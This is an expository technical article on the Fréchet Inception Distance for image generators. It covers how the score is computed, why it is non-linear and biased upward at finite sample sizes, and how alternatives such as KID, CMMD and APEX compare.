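# Fréchet Inception Distance between real data splits: sampling bias and hidden generalisation gaps

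## How the Fréchet Inception Distance is computed

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is the most widely used score for models that generate images. It compares a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones and gives a single number that falls as the two sets become more alike. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it, and researchers have since used it to rank generators, choose between settings and decide when to stop training.

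### Image generators and data splits

A generative image model turns random numbers into a picture. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, write this as a = g(Z), where Z is a list of random values drawn from a normal distribution, g is a neural network and a is the resulting image. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), g learns by competing with a second network that tries to tell its output from real pictures. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it, usually over many steps. Both learn from a collection of real images, and their output is meant to follow the same distribution as that collection, with the same subjects in the same proportions and the same variety within each subject.

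Researchers divide such a collection before training begins. They use the training set to fit the network's weights and a validation set to compare settings or versions of the model. They keep a test set aside until the end, to check the finished model on data it had no chance to fit. All the parts should come from the same source, so that a model that does much better on the training set than on the test set has probably overfitted. In practice, people use these names more loosely. ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, has 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, and people who work on image generation commonly treat the validation images as their held-out set.

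A classifier can be checked against the correct label of each held-out image. For a generator, no test image is the correct output for a particular random input, so generated and real images have to be compared as whole sets. One possible measure is the likelihood, the probability that a model gives to real data, but Heusel and colleagues objected that it depends heavily on assumptions about noise and that single samples can dominate it. They also criticised the Inception Score, then the usual measure for GANs. It rewards a generator when a classifier labels its images confidently and the labels vary from image to image, but it makes no use of real images.

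### The four steps

The first step is to resize every image, real or generated, to 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of the feature network. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) showed that the resizing method changes the score. Shrinking an image discards detail, so a sound routine blurs the image first, with more blur for greater shrinkage. The common FID programs in TensorFlow and PyTorch instead used a filter of fixed width. When they reduced 1,024-pixel portraits, hair and glasses came out jagged, the features shifted, and the two programs gave different results. Compression also affects the score. If the training images are JPEG-compressed, compressing the generated images too can lower the FID without any change to the generator. Parmar and colleagues released a standard routine to remove these differences. Without one, a small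 gap between scores from two laboratories may come from the image-processing code.

Each resized image then goes through Inception-v3, which extracts its features. The network was trained to sort ImageNet photographs into categories, which limits what those features capture. According to *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022), the network produces 2,048 feature maps near its end, each an 8 by 8 grid of activations. The last pooling layer averages the 64 values in each grid, which leaves 2,048 numbers per image and discards the position of each feature in the picture. The calculation omits the final layer, which would turn these numbers into category scores.

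The third step summarises each set. For n images with feature vectors x₁, …, xₙ, the mean and covariance are

μ = (1/n) Σ xᵢ

S = (1/(n − 1)) Σ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ

The mean μ is a list of 2,048 averages. The covariance S is a 2,048 by 2,048 table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and every other entry measures how much two features vary together. Because the table is symmetric, it has 2,098,176 distinct entries, all of which must be estimated from the sample. Berthet and colleagues point out that the table cannot have full rank with 2,048 images or fewer, meaning that it shows no variation in some directions of the feature space. The calculation no longer needs the images once μ and S are computed, so research groups can publish reference statistics for a dataset and let others reuse them.

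The last step puts the two means and two covariances into one formula:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁S₂)^(1/2))

The first term is the squared straight-line distance between the means. In the second, Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and (S₁S₂)^(1/2) is the matrix that gives S₁S₂ when multiplied by itself. If both sets have the same covariance S, this square root is S, and the second term is Tr(S + S − 2S) = 0. In *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) write the square root in a symmetric form that has the same trace. They also state that, for two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, the formula equals the squared 2-Wasserstein distance. If we picture each distribution as a cloud of points, this is the smallest average squared distance that the points can travel to turn one cloud into the other.

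### A worked case with one feature

Suppose that the network gave one number per image instead of 2,048. The covariances are then the ordinary variances s₁² and s₂², the square root of their product is s₁s₂, and the second term becomes s₁² + s₂² − 2s₁s₂, which is (s₁ − s₂)². So

FID = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

Suppose the real images have mean 3 and standard deviation 2, and the generated images have mean 4 and standard deviation 1.5. The means contribute (3 − 4)² = 1 and the spreads contribute (2 − 1.5)² = 0.25, so the FID is 1.25. The longer form of the second term also gives 4 + 2.25 − 2√(4 × 2.25) = 6.25 − 6 = 0.25. The FID is also the smallest average squared distance that points must move to turn the real distribution into the generated one. Here, that means shifting every value up by 1 and shrinking its distance from the new mean by a quarter, which gives an average squared move of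 1.25.

Very different faults can produce the same score. A generator with the right spread and a mean that is off by 1 gets an FID of 1. So does a generator whose output has the right mean but too little variety, with a standard deviation of 1 where the real images have 2. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues list among the measure's known weaknesses that it combines resemblance and variety in a single value.

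When the features are uncorrelated within each set, the FID is the sum of the 2,048 one-feature distances. A score of 1 can therefore come from tiny mismatches in every feature. If every standard deviation matched and every mean differed by 0.022, the FID would be about 0.99.

Two different distributions can have a score of zero. For example, suppose a feature equals −1 for half of one set and +1 for the other half, while in a second set it follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Both sets have the same mean and standard deviation, so the distance between them is zero.

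### Where the measure came from and how researchers report it

Heusel and colleagues knowingly accepted that limitation. They started from the fact that two distributions are equal when the averages of a rich enough family of functions agree under both. They used polynomials of the Inception-v3 features as the family and, "for practical reasons", kept only the first two moments, the mean and the covariance. They chose a Gaussian because it is the maximum-entropy distribution for a given mean and covariance, so it adds the fewest assumptions beyond them. They wrote the result as d², and researchers quote this squared value as the FID, without taking the root.

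The FID was tested on images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, damaged in six ways: noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls, black and white specks, and the replacement of some faces with ImageNet pictures. The FID rose steadily with the damage in all six cases. The Inception Score fluctuated or stayed flat in some of them, and in the worst case moved the wrong way. This is good evidence that the FID reacts to visible damage, but it doesn't show how the FID handles small differences between good images. The reference statistics covered all the CelebA images, including the undamaged faces each test started from, so the experiment could not show how a fresh set of real faces would score.

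For their own GANs, they compared 50,000 generated images with the whole training set, and the convention has barely changed since. *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) compares 50,000 generated images with statistics from the full ImageNet training set, using the same reference statistics as earlier work so that the scores are comparable. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, call this setup standard practice.

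The set of real images varies between papers. *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* (2026) uses rebuilt reference sets of 25,000 images for CelebA-HQ, 60,000 for the face collection FFHQ, 202,599 for CelebA and 1,281,167 for ImageNet. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues drew 50,000 real images at random from the training data instead of using all of it. These choices affect the score because finite samples inflate it. The convention of evaluating a model against its own training images is also odd by the usual standards of machine learning.

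### Population values, estimates and two imaginary generators

People use the name FID for two different quantities. The population distance is the value the formula would approach with unlimited samples from both sources, and it is a fixed property of those sources. The plug-in estimate is the value a program computes by applying the same formula to the means and covariances of the available samples. Two finite samples from one source almost never have identical means and covariances, so the estimate is almost always above zero even when the population distance is zero.

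The split baseline is the FID between two disjoint sets of real images, such as a training set and a test set. It shows what the procedure returns when neither set contains generated images.

A model's train-test gap is the FID of its generated images to the test set minus their FID to the training set. A model that scores 3.4 against the test set and 3.1 against the training set has a gap of 0.3. A positive gap means that the generated images are closer to the training set than to the test set.

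A perfect generator would draw new images from the true data distribution, which is equivalent to collecting more photographs in the same way. A copier would output only training images. FID is usually computed against the training set, so if the copier returns every training image once, its output has the same mean and covariance as the reference and its FID is exactly zero. The perfect generator is not guaranteed to score zero, so FID can rank the copier above it even though the copier produces nothing new.

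Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, separate two properties that are often merged: novelty, the absence of copies, and fidelity, the quality of the images and their match to the true distribution. A model generalises, in their usage, when it achieves both. This rules out a model that outputs pure noise, despite its perfect novelty, and one that copies its training images, despite its high fidelity. Searching the output for near-duplicates of training images tests only novelty, so a model that never draws a rare subject, or draws every subject badly, could pass. The FID measures fidelity but not novelty, because it uses averages over whole sets and never compares individual images. The train-test gap in FID appears to test both, since it applies the usual check for overfitting in classifiers to generators, but it works only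 if copying moves the two scores apart by more than the error in measuring them.

That error matters more now than it did in 2017. The best GANs in Heusel and colleagues' first experiments scored 24.8 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and 9.5 on photographs of bedrooms. Their new training method often improved on the old one by about ten points. In the ImageNet comparison by Yang and colleagues, the diffusion-type models SiT-XL/2 and REPA-E score 2.12 and 1.17, less than one point apart. The 50,000 real validation photographs, measured against the training set in the same way, score 1.68, which places them between the two models. A generator that Yang and colleagues trained directly to lower the FID reached 0.72, yet people still chose real photographs more often than the output of their strongest generators. Because two sets of real photographs do not score zero,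 it is unclear what a one-point difference between two models means.

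## Why the Fréchet distance is non-linear in the data

The ImageNet validation photographs have an FID of 1.68 against the training set, but subtracting 1.68 from a model's FID does not isolate the model's own error. The subtraction would be reasonable if the FID were linear in the data, as an average is. The mean of a pooled set is the weighted average of the means of its parts, and random errors in a sample mean cancel out over many samples. The FID has neither property, because its formula contains squares and a matrix square root, and its value never falls below zero.

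### Why a baseline cannot be subtracted

When each image has only one feature, an image set can be plotted as a point in a plane, with the feature's mean and standard deviation as coordinates. The FID between two sets is the squared straight-line distance between their points. Straight-line distances satisfy the triangle inequality, which means the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C, but squared distances can violate it. If A, B and C lie at 0, 1 and 2 along a line, the squared distances are 1 from A to B and 1 from B to C, but 4 from A to C.

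With 2,048 features, the square root of the FID still satisfies the triangle inequality, because it is the 2-Wasserstein distance between the fitted Gaussians. Moving the points of A to B and then to C is one way of moving them to C, so the distance from A to C cannot exceed the sum of the distances from A to B and from B to C. The inequality also holds for plug-in estimates if all three comparisons use the same computed means and covariances.

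Suppose that a training set has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, and a test set has mean 3.5 and standard deviation 2. The split baseline is 0.5² = 0.25. Here are three generators that are equally far from the test set:

| Generator's mean | Generator's standard deviation | FID to test set | FID to training set | FID to training set minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
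| 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

Subtracting the baseline gives the distance to the test set only for the generator with mean 3.5. Its error is at right angles to the difference between the two real sets, so the squared distances add by Pythagoras' theorem. If the error is not at right angles to that difference, the remainder can be too large or negative.

The same problem arises with real scores. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, SiT-XL/2 scored 2.12 against the training set, and the FID between the training and validation sets was 1.68. The square roots of these scores are 1.456 and 1.296, so the root of the model's FID to the validation set must lie between their difference, 0.160, and their sum, 2.752. The FID itself could therefore be anywhere from 0.03 to 7.57, and has to be measured directly.

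Marion and Wu used the triangle inequality to explain why their generators stayed almost equally far from the training and test sets throughout training. They argued that because the two sets are close to each other, a generator's distance to one should nearly match its distance to the other. The square roots of the two FIDs do differ by at most the square root of the split baseline, but the FIDs themselves can differ by more. With a split baseline of 1, a model that scores 100 against the training set must score between 81 and 121 against the test set, while a model that scores 4 can score between 1 and 9. The argument therefore works best for poor generators. When a model's score is close to the baseline, as the best scores now are, the inequality hardly constrains the ratio between the two scores.

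### Why scores of parts cannot be averaged

Suppose half of a collection has mean −1, the other half has mean +1, and both halves have standard deviation 1. The whole collection has mean 0. Its variance is 2, with 1 from the spread within each half and 1 from the distance between them, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. A generator with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.41 has an FID of 0 against the whole collection, but 1 + 0.41² = 1.17 against each half. A generator with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has an FID of 1 against each half and 0.17 against the whole. Averaging the FIDs against the halves would therefore favour the second generator, which has too little variety.

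The square root makes the distance non-linear in the data even when the parts have equal means. If two halves of a dataset have the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and 3, the pooled variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, so the pooled standard deviation is 2.24. But the generator with the lowest average FID to the two halves has a standard deviation of 2.

*Consistent Distributed Ranking of Generative Models via Kernel Distances* (Wang, Farnia and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for photographs spread over many users' devices, where privacy may prevent anyone from pooling them. It proves that if the users' mean features differ and there are fewer users than features, no way of combining the separate scores, including averaging, can always recover the ranking on the pooled data. The paper also tests two versions of a face generator that differed in variety, using six simulated users. Each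 user's images were similar to one another but different from the other users' images. The two versions' scores differed by at most 1 for every user and averaged 195.04 and 195.37, but against the pooled images the scores were 100.49 and 190.93. The simulated users were deliberately extreme, and random splits of one dataset would differ far less. Even so, the average FID over ImageNet's 1,000 categories is not the FID for ImageNet, and a generator with a low average can still match the whole dataset poorly.

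### Why random error does not cancel at zero

The mean and standard deviation of a finite image sample usually differ slightly from those of its source. Suppose a source has a standard deviation of 2, and samples from it have the correct mean but a standard deviation of 1.9 half the time and 2.1 the other half. Compared with a second source that has the same mean and a standard deviation of 1, these samples have FIDs of 0.81 and 1.21. The true FID is 1, so the errors of −0.19 and +0.21 nearly cancel, and the average FID is 1.01.

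If we compare the samples with their own source instead, the FID is 0.01 both times. The true value is zero, the lowest possible, so an error in either direction raises the result. The average excess is 0.01 in both comparisons, but it is 1% of the average score in the first and all of it in the second. When both sets in a split baseline come from the same source, the whole score is likewise excess. In practice, the excess is much larger than 0.01, because errors accumulate over 2,048 features and the relationships between them.

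### Why no unbiased estimate exists

An estimator is unbiased if its average over repeated samples equals the population value. The plug-in estimator of the FID is biased, and *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) proves that no estimator of the FID is unbiased for all distributions.

Their proof compares two curves. Fix a target distribution, and suppose that some rule turns any n images into an unbiased estimate of the FID to that target. Take two sources, P₀ and P₁, and draw each of the n images from P₁ with probability α and from P₀ otherwise. The sample contains k images from P₁ with probability C(n, k) αᵏ(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) counts the ways of choosing k images out of n. Let Eₖ be the rule's average result for such samples. Its average result over all samples is then

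Σ C(n, k) αᵏ(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ᵏ Eₖ, summed from k = 0 to n

The values Eₖ do not depend on α. Whatever the rule, its average is therefore a polynomial in α of degree at most n.

The FID follows a different kind of curve. With one feature and two normal sources, the mixture has mean and variance

μ_α = (1 − α)μ₀ + αμ₁

s_α² = (1 − α)s₀² + αs₁² + α(1 − α)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

and its FID to a normal target with mean μ and standard deviation s is

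(μ_α − μ)² + s_α² + s² − 2s·s_α

The first three terms are polynomials of degree two at most. The last term contains s_α, the square root of a polynomial, which is not a polynomial unless P₀ and P₁ are the same. For instance, if both sources have mean 0, their variances are 1 and 4, and the target has mean 0 and variance 1, then the FID is 2 + 3α − 2√(1 + 3α). Differentiating a polynomial of degree n n + 1 times gives zero, but no number of differentiations removes this square root. The two curves therefore cannot agree for every α, so the supposed rule does not exist. The argument extends to targets that are also unknown and have to be estimated from images.

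The proof requires the estimate to be unbiased for mixtures of Gaussians, so it leaves open whether one could be unbiased for Gaussian distributions alone. Bińkowski and colleagues considered this of little practical use because real features are clearly not Gaussian. The proof rules out a bias of exactly zero, but the bias may still be made small, because a polynomial of high degree can approximate a square root very closely. Chen and colleagues try to reduce the bias by assuming Gaussian features and cancelling it in stages. They trace the difficulty to the covariance term, which contains the square root. The squared distance between the means is a polynomial and has an unbiased estimate.

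### The Kernel Inception Distance

A measure that is a polynomial in α avoids the obstacle. One such measure is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel k(x, y), a function that scores how similar two feature vectors are, and compares similarity within the two sources with similarity between them:

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

Here E stands for an average, x and x′ are independent draws from one source, and y and y′ are independent draws from the other. Each term involves two draws, so the expression is quadratic in the mixing weight, and two images from each source are enough for an unbiased estimate. The estimate averages k over all pairs of different images within each set and over all pairs that take one image from each. It excludes pairs of an image with itself because they would inflate the similarity within a set. When the sources are identical,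 individual estimates can fall above or below zero, but their average is zero.

The quadratic form also solves the pooling problem. Wang and colleagues proved that, for any kernel, the average of the users' scores exceeds the pooled score by the same amount for every generator, so both scores rank the generators identically. In their ImageNet experiment, with images spread over 100 simulated users, the difference was about 0.8.

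Bińkowski and colleagues proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which is the squared MMD of Inception-v3 features with the kernel

k(x, y) = (xᵀy/d + 1)³

where d = 2,048. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, expanded the cube and obtained an exact formula for the population value:

KID = (3/d)‖Δμ‖² + (3/d²)‖ΔM₂‖² + (1/d³)‖ΔM₃‖²

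Δ is the difference between the two sources. M₂ contains the average product of every pair of features, and M₃ contains the average product of every three. KID therefore compares everything that the FID compares, plus third-order properties such as skewness, and it needs no square root. When Bińkowski and colleagues compared the training and test sets of CIFAR-10, the KID estimates centred on zero even for small samples, whereas the FID estimates did not. Computing KID takes time proportional to the square of the number of images, so they drew 1,000 images at a time and averaged 100 estimates, which adds no bias because each estimate is unbiased.

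An unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to detect a difference. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski took separate samples of real images, altered the features of one sample in a known way, and ran a permutation test, which shuffles images between the two sets many times and checks whether the original distance is unusually large. With 780 images per side and Inception-v3 features, KID detected a small shift of the mean in all 20 runs but a 10% reduction in spread in only 4, although both changes had the same transport distance. When the change was a rotation that preserved the mean and total variance, KID detected it in only 3 of 20 runs, and in 2 of 5 runs with 20,000 images per side. In the same kind of test with only 390 images per side, the Fréchet distance detected the shift and the reduced spread in 13 of 20 runs each, and the rotation in 16. KID's formula contains the covariance, but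 at these sample sizes KID reacts mainly to the mean.

### What the Gaussian fit leaves out

The FID treats each set of features as Gaussian, but real features are not. Inception-v3 replaces negative activations with zero, so no feature is negative, and Bińkowski and colleagues report that about 2% of them are exactly zero. They found that a Gaussian with its negative values replaced by zero fits reasonably well. *Rethinking FID*, by Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, adds that a network trained to separate 1,000 categories should produce features in many clusters rather than one bell-shaped cloud. Their three standard normality tests on COCO 30K, a set of 30,000 everyday photographs, all rejected a Gaussian with p-values of practically zero.

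One of these tests measures kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has unusually many extreme values. *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID* (2024) reports a result 19,023 standard deviations from what a Gaussian would give. That number depends heavily on the sample size and the number of features. The kurtosis itself differs from the Gaussian value by about 15%. The features are certainly not Gaussian, but a p-value near zero does not measure how much this distorts the FID.

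Jayasumana and colleagues also showed how badly the fit can fail. They compared a two-dimensional Gaussian, centred on the origin with variance σ² in every direction, with a mixture of four equally likely Gaussians centred at distance λ to the left, to the right, above and below the origin. As they moved the four clusters apart, they reduced the variance of each to σ² − λ²/2. The spread of the centres adds λ²/2 in each direction, so the mixture's variance stayed at σ², and its mean stayed at zero. The Fréchet distance was 0 at every step, even when the mixture had split into four separate clusters, while the MMD rose from 0 to 244.9.

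Jayasumana and colleagues chose the clusters to make the means and covariances match exactly, so the demonstration shows that such a failure can happen, but not how often it does with real generators.

CMMD, a proposed replacement for FID, is the squared MMD of features from CLIP, a network trained to match 400 million images with their captions. It uses the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²) with σ = 10 and multiplies the result by 1,000. With this kernel, the population MMD is zero only if the two feature distributions are identical, whereas KID is zero whenever their first three moments agree.

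CMMD can detect any difference in principle, but in practice it mostly compares average CLIP features. CLIP's feature vectors have length one, so the squared distance between two of them is at most 4, and with σ = 10 the kernel varies only between 0.98 and 1. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski show that the MMD with such a wide kernel is approximately the squared difference between the means, divided by σ². If we expand the kernel for these vectors, the term for M₂ has 1/200 of the weight of the term for the mean. The four-cluster demonstration is therefore weak evidence that CMMD would detect a similar change in real images.

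Jayasumana and colleagues also asked people to compare images from Muse, a text-to-image model, with images from a version they had stopped early to make it worse. Raters preferred the full model for 92.5% of the prompts and the early-stopped one for 6.9%. CMMD was lower, and so better, for the full model (0.721 against 0.951), but the FID was lower for the early-stopped one (18.42 against 21.40). KID was also lower for the early-stopped model, even though it doesn't involve fitting a Gaussian. This suggests that the features contributed more to the wrong ranking than the Gaussian fit did, though KID, like the FID, is insensitive to some higher moments.

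*APEX* (Gallegati, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) avoids both Gaussian fits and kernels. It projects the features onto many random directions, computes the transport distance along each, and averages the squared distances. This takes the full shape of each projection into account. But the measure cannot be negative either, so random error still raises it when the two sources are identical.

How much the Gaussian fit matters depends on what we take the FID to measure. Chen and colleagues call the measurement "ill-posed" unless the features are close to Gaussian. In 2018, Bińkowski and colleagues had also stressed that the features are not Gaussian, but they noted that the FID is still a well-defined pseudometric for any distributions with finite means and covariances. A pseudometric is a distance that can be zero between two different distributions. Strictly, the pseudometric is the square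 root of the FID, which satisfies the triangle inequality. On this view, the FID compares means and covariances, and the Gaussian is only a convenient way of turning them into one number.

This view is sound, but under it the FID can no longer be interpreted as the smallest average squared move that turns one set of features into the other. For distributions that are not Gaussian, the formula gives only a lower bound on that move, a result that Radzikowski and Modrzejewski credit to Gelbrich. In the earlier example of a feature that is always −1 or +1, the FID to the normal distribution with the same mean and variance is zero, but turning one into the other requires an average squared move of at least 0.40. A population FID above zero therefore proves that two feature distributions differ, but they can also differ when it is zero.

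Two sets of real images from the same source have the same population mean and covariance, whatever the shape of the distribution, so the Gaussian fit does not explain why the FID between them is above zero.

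## Why finite samples push the distance upwards

The FID between two sets of photographs from the same source comes entirely from errors in estimating their means and covariances. For Gaussian features, we can calculate the average FID from the sample sizes and feature variances.

### Errors in the means

For any covariance, the feature space has 2,048 perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated. Rotating the features of both image sets to line up with these directions makes the calculation easier and leaves the FID unchanged. Let Lᵢ be the variance along direction i. These variances are the eigenvalues of the covariance, and their sum, T, is the total variance of the features.

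Along direction i, the average of n images misses the true mean by a random amount with variance Lᵢ/n. The average of a second, independent sample of m images misses it by an amount with variance Lᵢ/m. The squared difference between the two averages is therefore Lᵢ/n + Lᵢ/m on average. Over all directions, the first term of the FID has an average of

(1/n + 1/m) Σ Lᵢ

This part of the calculation does not depend on the features being Gaussian.

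### Errors in the covariances

Let Dᵢⱼ be the difference between the two sample covariances in row i and column j. For Gaussian features, its average square is

(1/n + 1/m) LᵢLⱼ

when i and j differ, and twice that on the diagonal, where i = j.

We then need to know how much a given difference adds to the FID. With one feature, the covariance term is (s₁ − s₂)². If the true variance is L and the sample variances differ by a small amount D, the standard deviations differ by about D/(2√L), so the term is about D²/(4L). With many features, expanding the matrix square root to second order gives

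½ Σᵢⱼ Dᵢⱼ²/(Lᵢ + Lⱼ)

where the sum runs over every row and column. With a single feature this reduces to D²/(4L), as it should.

Putting in the average squares, and counting the diagonal twice, gives an average covariance term of

(1/n + 1/m) × [0.25 Σ Lᵢ + 0.5 Σᵢⱼ LᵢLⱼ/(Lᵢ + Lⱼ)]

Adding the errors in the means gives the sampling bias to leading order:

(1/n + 1/m) × [1.25 Σ Lᵢ + 0.5 Σᵢⱼ LᵢLⱼ/(Lᵢ + Lⱼ)]

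The quantity in square brackets is the bias constant, c. It depends on the features and their source but not on the number of images, so the bias is roughly c/n + c/m, which halves when both sample sizes double.

Chen and colleagues analyse the case where one set's mean and covariance are known exactly. This is approximately true when a laboratory reuses statistics from more than a million training images. Only the c/n term then remains, and their second-order term agrees with the formula above.

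Their analysis also shows that the bias is upward even when the two sources differ. They split the error in the covariance term into two parts. The first is proportional to the error in the sample covariance and averages to zero, because the sample covariance is unbiased. The second is a squared distance between two covariances, so it is never negative. The argument also holds for non-Gaussian features. These change the value of c, since the entries of a sample covariance vary more when extreme values are common, but they cannot make the bias negative.

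### A check with one feature

With one feature of variance L, the double sum has a single entry, L²/(2L) = L/2, so c = 1.25L + 0.25L = 1.5L. Bińkowski and colleagues give the exact average for one-dimensional normal distributions. If both sources have variance 1, it is

2 + 1/n + 1/m − 2dₙdₘ

where dₙ is the average standard deviation of a sample of n, a little below 1. For large samples dₙ is close to 1 − 1/(4n), and the expression becomes 1.5(1/n + 1/m), as expected. With 100 values in each sample, the exact average is 0.0301 and the approximation gives 0.0300.

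### Why 2,048 features make the bias large

Suppose that all 2,048 directions have variance 1. The first part of c is then 1.25 × 2,048 = 2,560. The double sum has 2,048² entries of ½ each, and half of that total is 1,048,576. So c is about 1,051,000, and two sets of 50,000 images from the same source would have an average FID of

1,051,000 × 2/50,000 ≈ 42

In this imaginary feature space, a perfect generator would score worse than Heusel and colleagues' best early GANs did on CIFAR-10 with real features. Errors in the two means account for only 0.08 of the score of 42. Nearly all of the rest comes from errors in the covariances between different directions. The true covariances are all zero, but no finite sample reproduces that exactly, and the small errors add up over about 2.1 million pairs.

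Real Inception-v3 features give a much smaller bias, probably in part because their variances are small. Every part of c in the formula is proportional to the variances, so features with a tenth of the variance have a tenth of the bias. The averaging in Inception-v3's last pooling layer tends to keep the variances small.

The other is concentration. The entry LᵢLⱼ/(Lᵢ + Lⱼ) is always less than the smaller of the two variances, so a pair adds little if either direction has little variance. If the total variance T is spread equally over r directions and the others have none, then

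c = T × (1.25 + r/4)

With T = 2,048 spread over all 2,048 directions, c is 1,051,000, as before. With the same T in only 100 directions, c is 53,760, and the distance between two sets of 50,000 images would be about 2.2 instead of 42. Some concentration is likely in a trained network because features that respond to related things, such as fur and ears, tend to rise and fall together.

### Repeated runs can agree on the wrong value

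The scores barely vary, so the bias is easy to miss. Chen and colleagues prove that, with d Gaussian features and one distribution known, the bias is at most of order d²/n, while the variance is at most of order d/n + d²/n². These bounds hold up to a constant factor when the features are scaled so that no direction has variance above 1 and the means are at most 1 apart. The bias reaches the d²/n rate when the variances are equal, so no general bound on the bias can have a better rate.

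The standard deviation is of order √(d/n) when the d/n term dominates the variance. That term comes from the part of the error that averages to zero, and it vanishes when the two distributions are identical. For two samples from one source, the standard deviation is therefore of order d/n, smaller than the largest possible bias by a factor of about d. It is so much smaller because the bias is a sum of a huge number of small positive amounts, which are individually unpredictable but have a total that hardly changes from sample to sample.

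Chen and colleagues simulated Gaussian data with 5,000 features, a true distance of 5 and samples of 100,000. Over 50 trials, the plug-in estimate averaged 37.86, more than seven times the true distance. Its standard deviation was only 0.014, so repeated measurements would have agreed to within a few hundredths and given no sign of the bias. The leading-order formula, adapted to two slightly different covariances, predicts an excess of 32.7, close to the observed 32.9.

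An error bar from repeated sampling measures how much the distance varies between samples, so a small one gives no information about the bias. Resampling the same images doesn't help either, because it measures the same kind of variation.

### The bias constant for real features

Chen and colleagues also measured the plug-in error on seven image generators trained on ImageNet, including GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece. Each generator produced 550,000 images. The researchers used the first 300,000 to compute a bias-corrected estimate of the population distance, which served as the reference value, and split the remaining 250,000 into five separate blocks for testing. They took each generator's median error over the five blocks, then averaged the medians across generators.

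| Generated images | Average plug-in error | Standard deviation across generators | Average error × number of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.588 | 0.134 | 35,900 |
| 20,000 | 1.724 | 0.060 | 34,500 |
| 30,000 | 1.107 | 0.032 | 33,200 |
| 40,000 | 0.804 | 0.026 | 32,200 |
| 50,000 | 0.629 | 0.027 | 31,500 |

The last column would be constant if the error were exactly c/n, but it falls by about an eighth, which may reflect higher-order terms, errors in the reference values, or both. At 300,000 images the plug-in estimate was still 0.118 above the corrected one, which implies a c of about 35,000. A c near 32,000 fits the standard sample of 50,000 images best, but the true value could be about 10% higher.

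With c = 32,000, 50,000 images from a perfect generator would score about 0.64 against exact reference statistics. Two independent sets of 50,000 images from one source would score about 1.28, because both sets contribute bias. For a current model such as REPA-E, which scores 1.17, sampling bias may account for more than half of the total.

Two scores can be compared only if they use the same sample size. A model evaluated with 10,000 images scores about 3 points worse than the same model evaluated with 50,000, a gap larger than the score of many recent generators.

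The measured c is about 3% of the value for 2,048 directions with variance 1. Small variance, concentrated variance or both could explain this, but c alone cannot separate the two effects. If all the directions had equal variance, each variance would be about 0.03, for a total of 62. Equal variances produce the largest possible c for a given total, so under the Gaussian formula the real total must be at least 62. A larger total would mean that the variance is concentrated.

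The number of features does not reliably predict the bias. Chen and colleagues repeated the measurement with CLIP and with DINOv2, a network trained without labels. At 50,000 images, the plug-in error with DINOv2 was 6.94, eleven times the 0.63 for Inception-v3, even though they used only 1,024 DINOv2 features. With 768 CLIP features, the error was 0.23. These errors do not show which network gives the more reliable ranking, because the distances are also on different scales. The DINOv2 distances for the seven generators ranged from about 40 to 211, so an error of 6.94 is a smaller share of the score than 0.63 is for Inception-v3.

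### Why a generator with too little variety can gain

Comparing generators at a fixed sample size can rank them incorrectly, because the bias differs between generators. The errors in a sample's mean and covariance depend on how much the generator's images vary. A generator with less variety needs fewer images to estimate both accurately, so its score contains less bias.

Bińkowski and colleagues constructed a one-dimensional example in which this upward bias reverses the ranking of two generators. The reference is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its statistics are known exactly. One generator matches it. The other has the right mean but a standard deviation of 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of generated samples. The true distances are 0 and 1/m², yet the imperfect generator has the lower average plug-in estimate whenever m is at least 2.

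With m = 100, the second generator has a standard deviation of 0.99 and a true distance of 0.0001. The estimates average 0.01504 for the perfect generator and 0.01489 for the imperfect one, so the imperfect generator scores better on average. A single estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.016, roughly a hundred times the difference between the averages, so one comparison would favour either generator with nearly equal probability.

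The same thing happens with many features. Suppose that a generator matches the reference except that its standard deviation is too small by a fraction ε in every direction. Its population distance is ε²T. Against exact reference statistics, its bias falls by about

ε(c + T)/n

The part of the bias from the mean is proportional to the generator's variance, so it falls by a fraction of about 2ε. The part from the covariance depends on a kind of geometric mean of the generator's and the reference's covariances, so it falls by a fraction ε. For a small enough ε, the reduction in bias exceeds the increase in the true distance, because the reduction is proportional to ε and the increase to ε².

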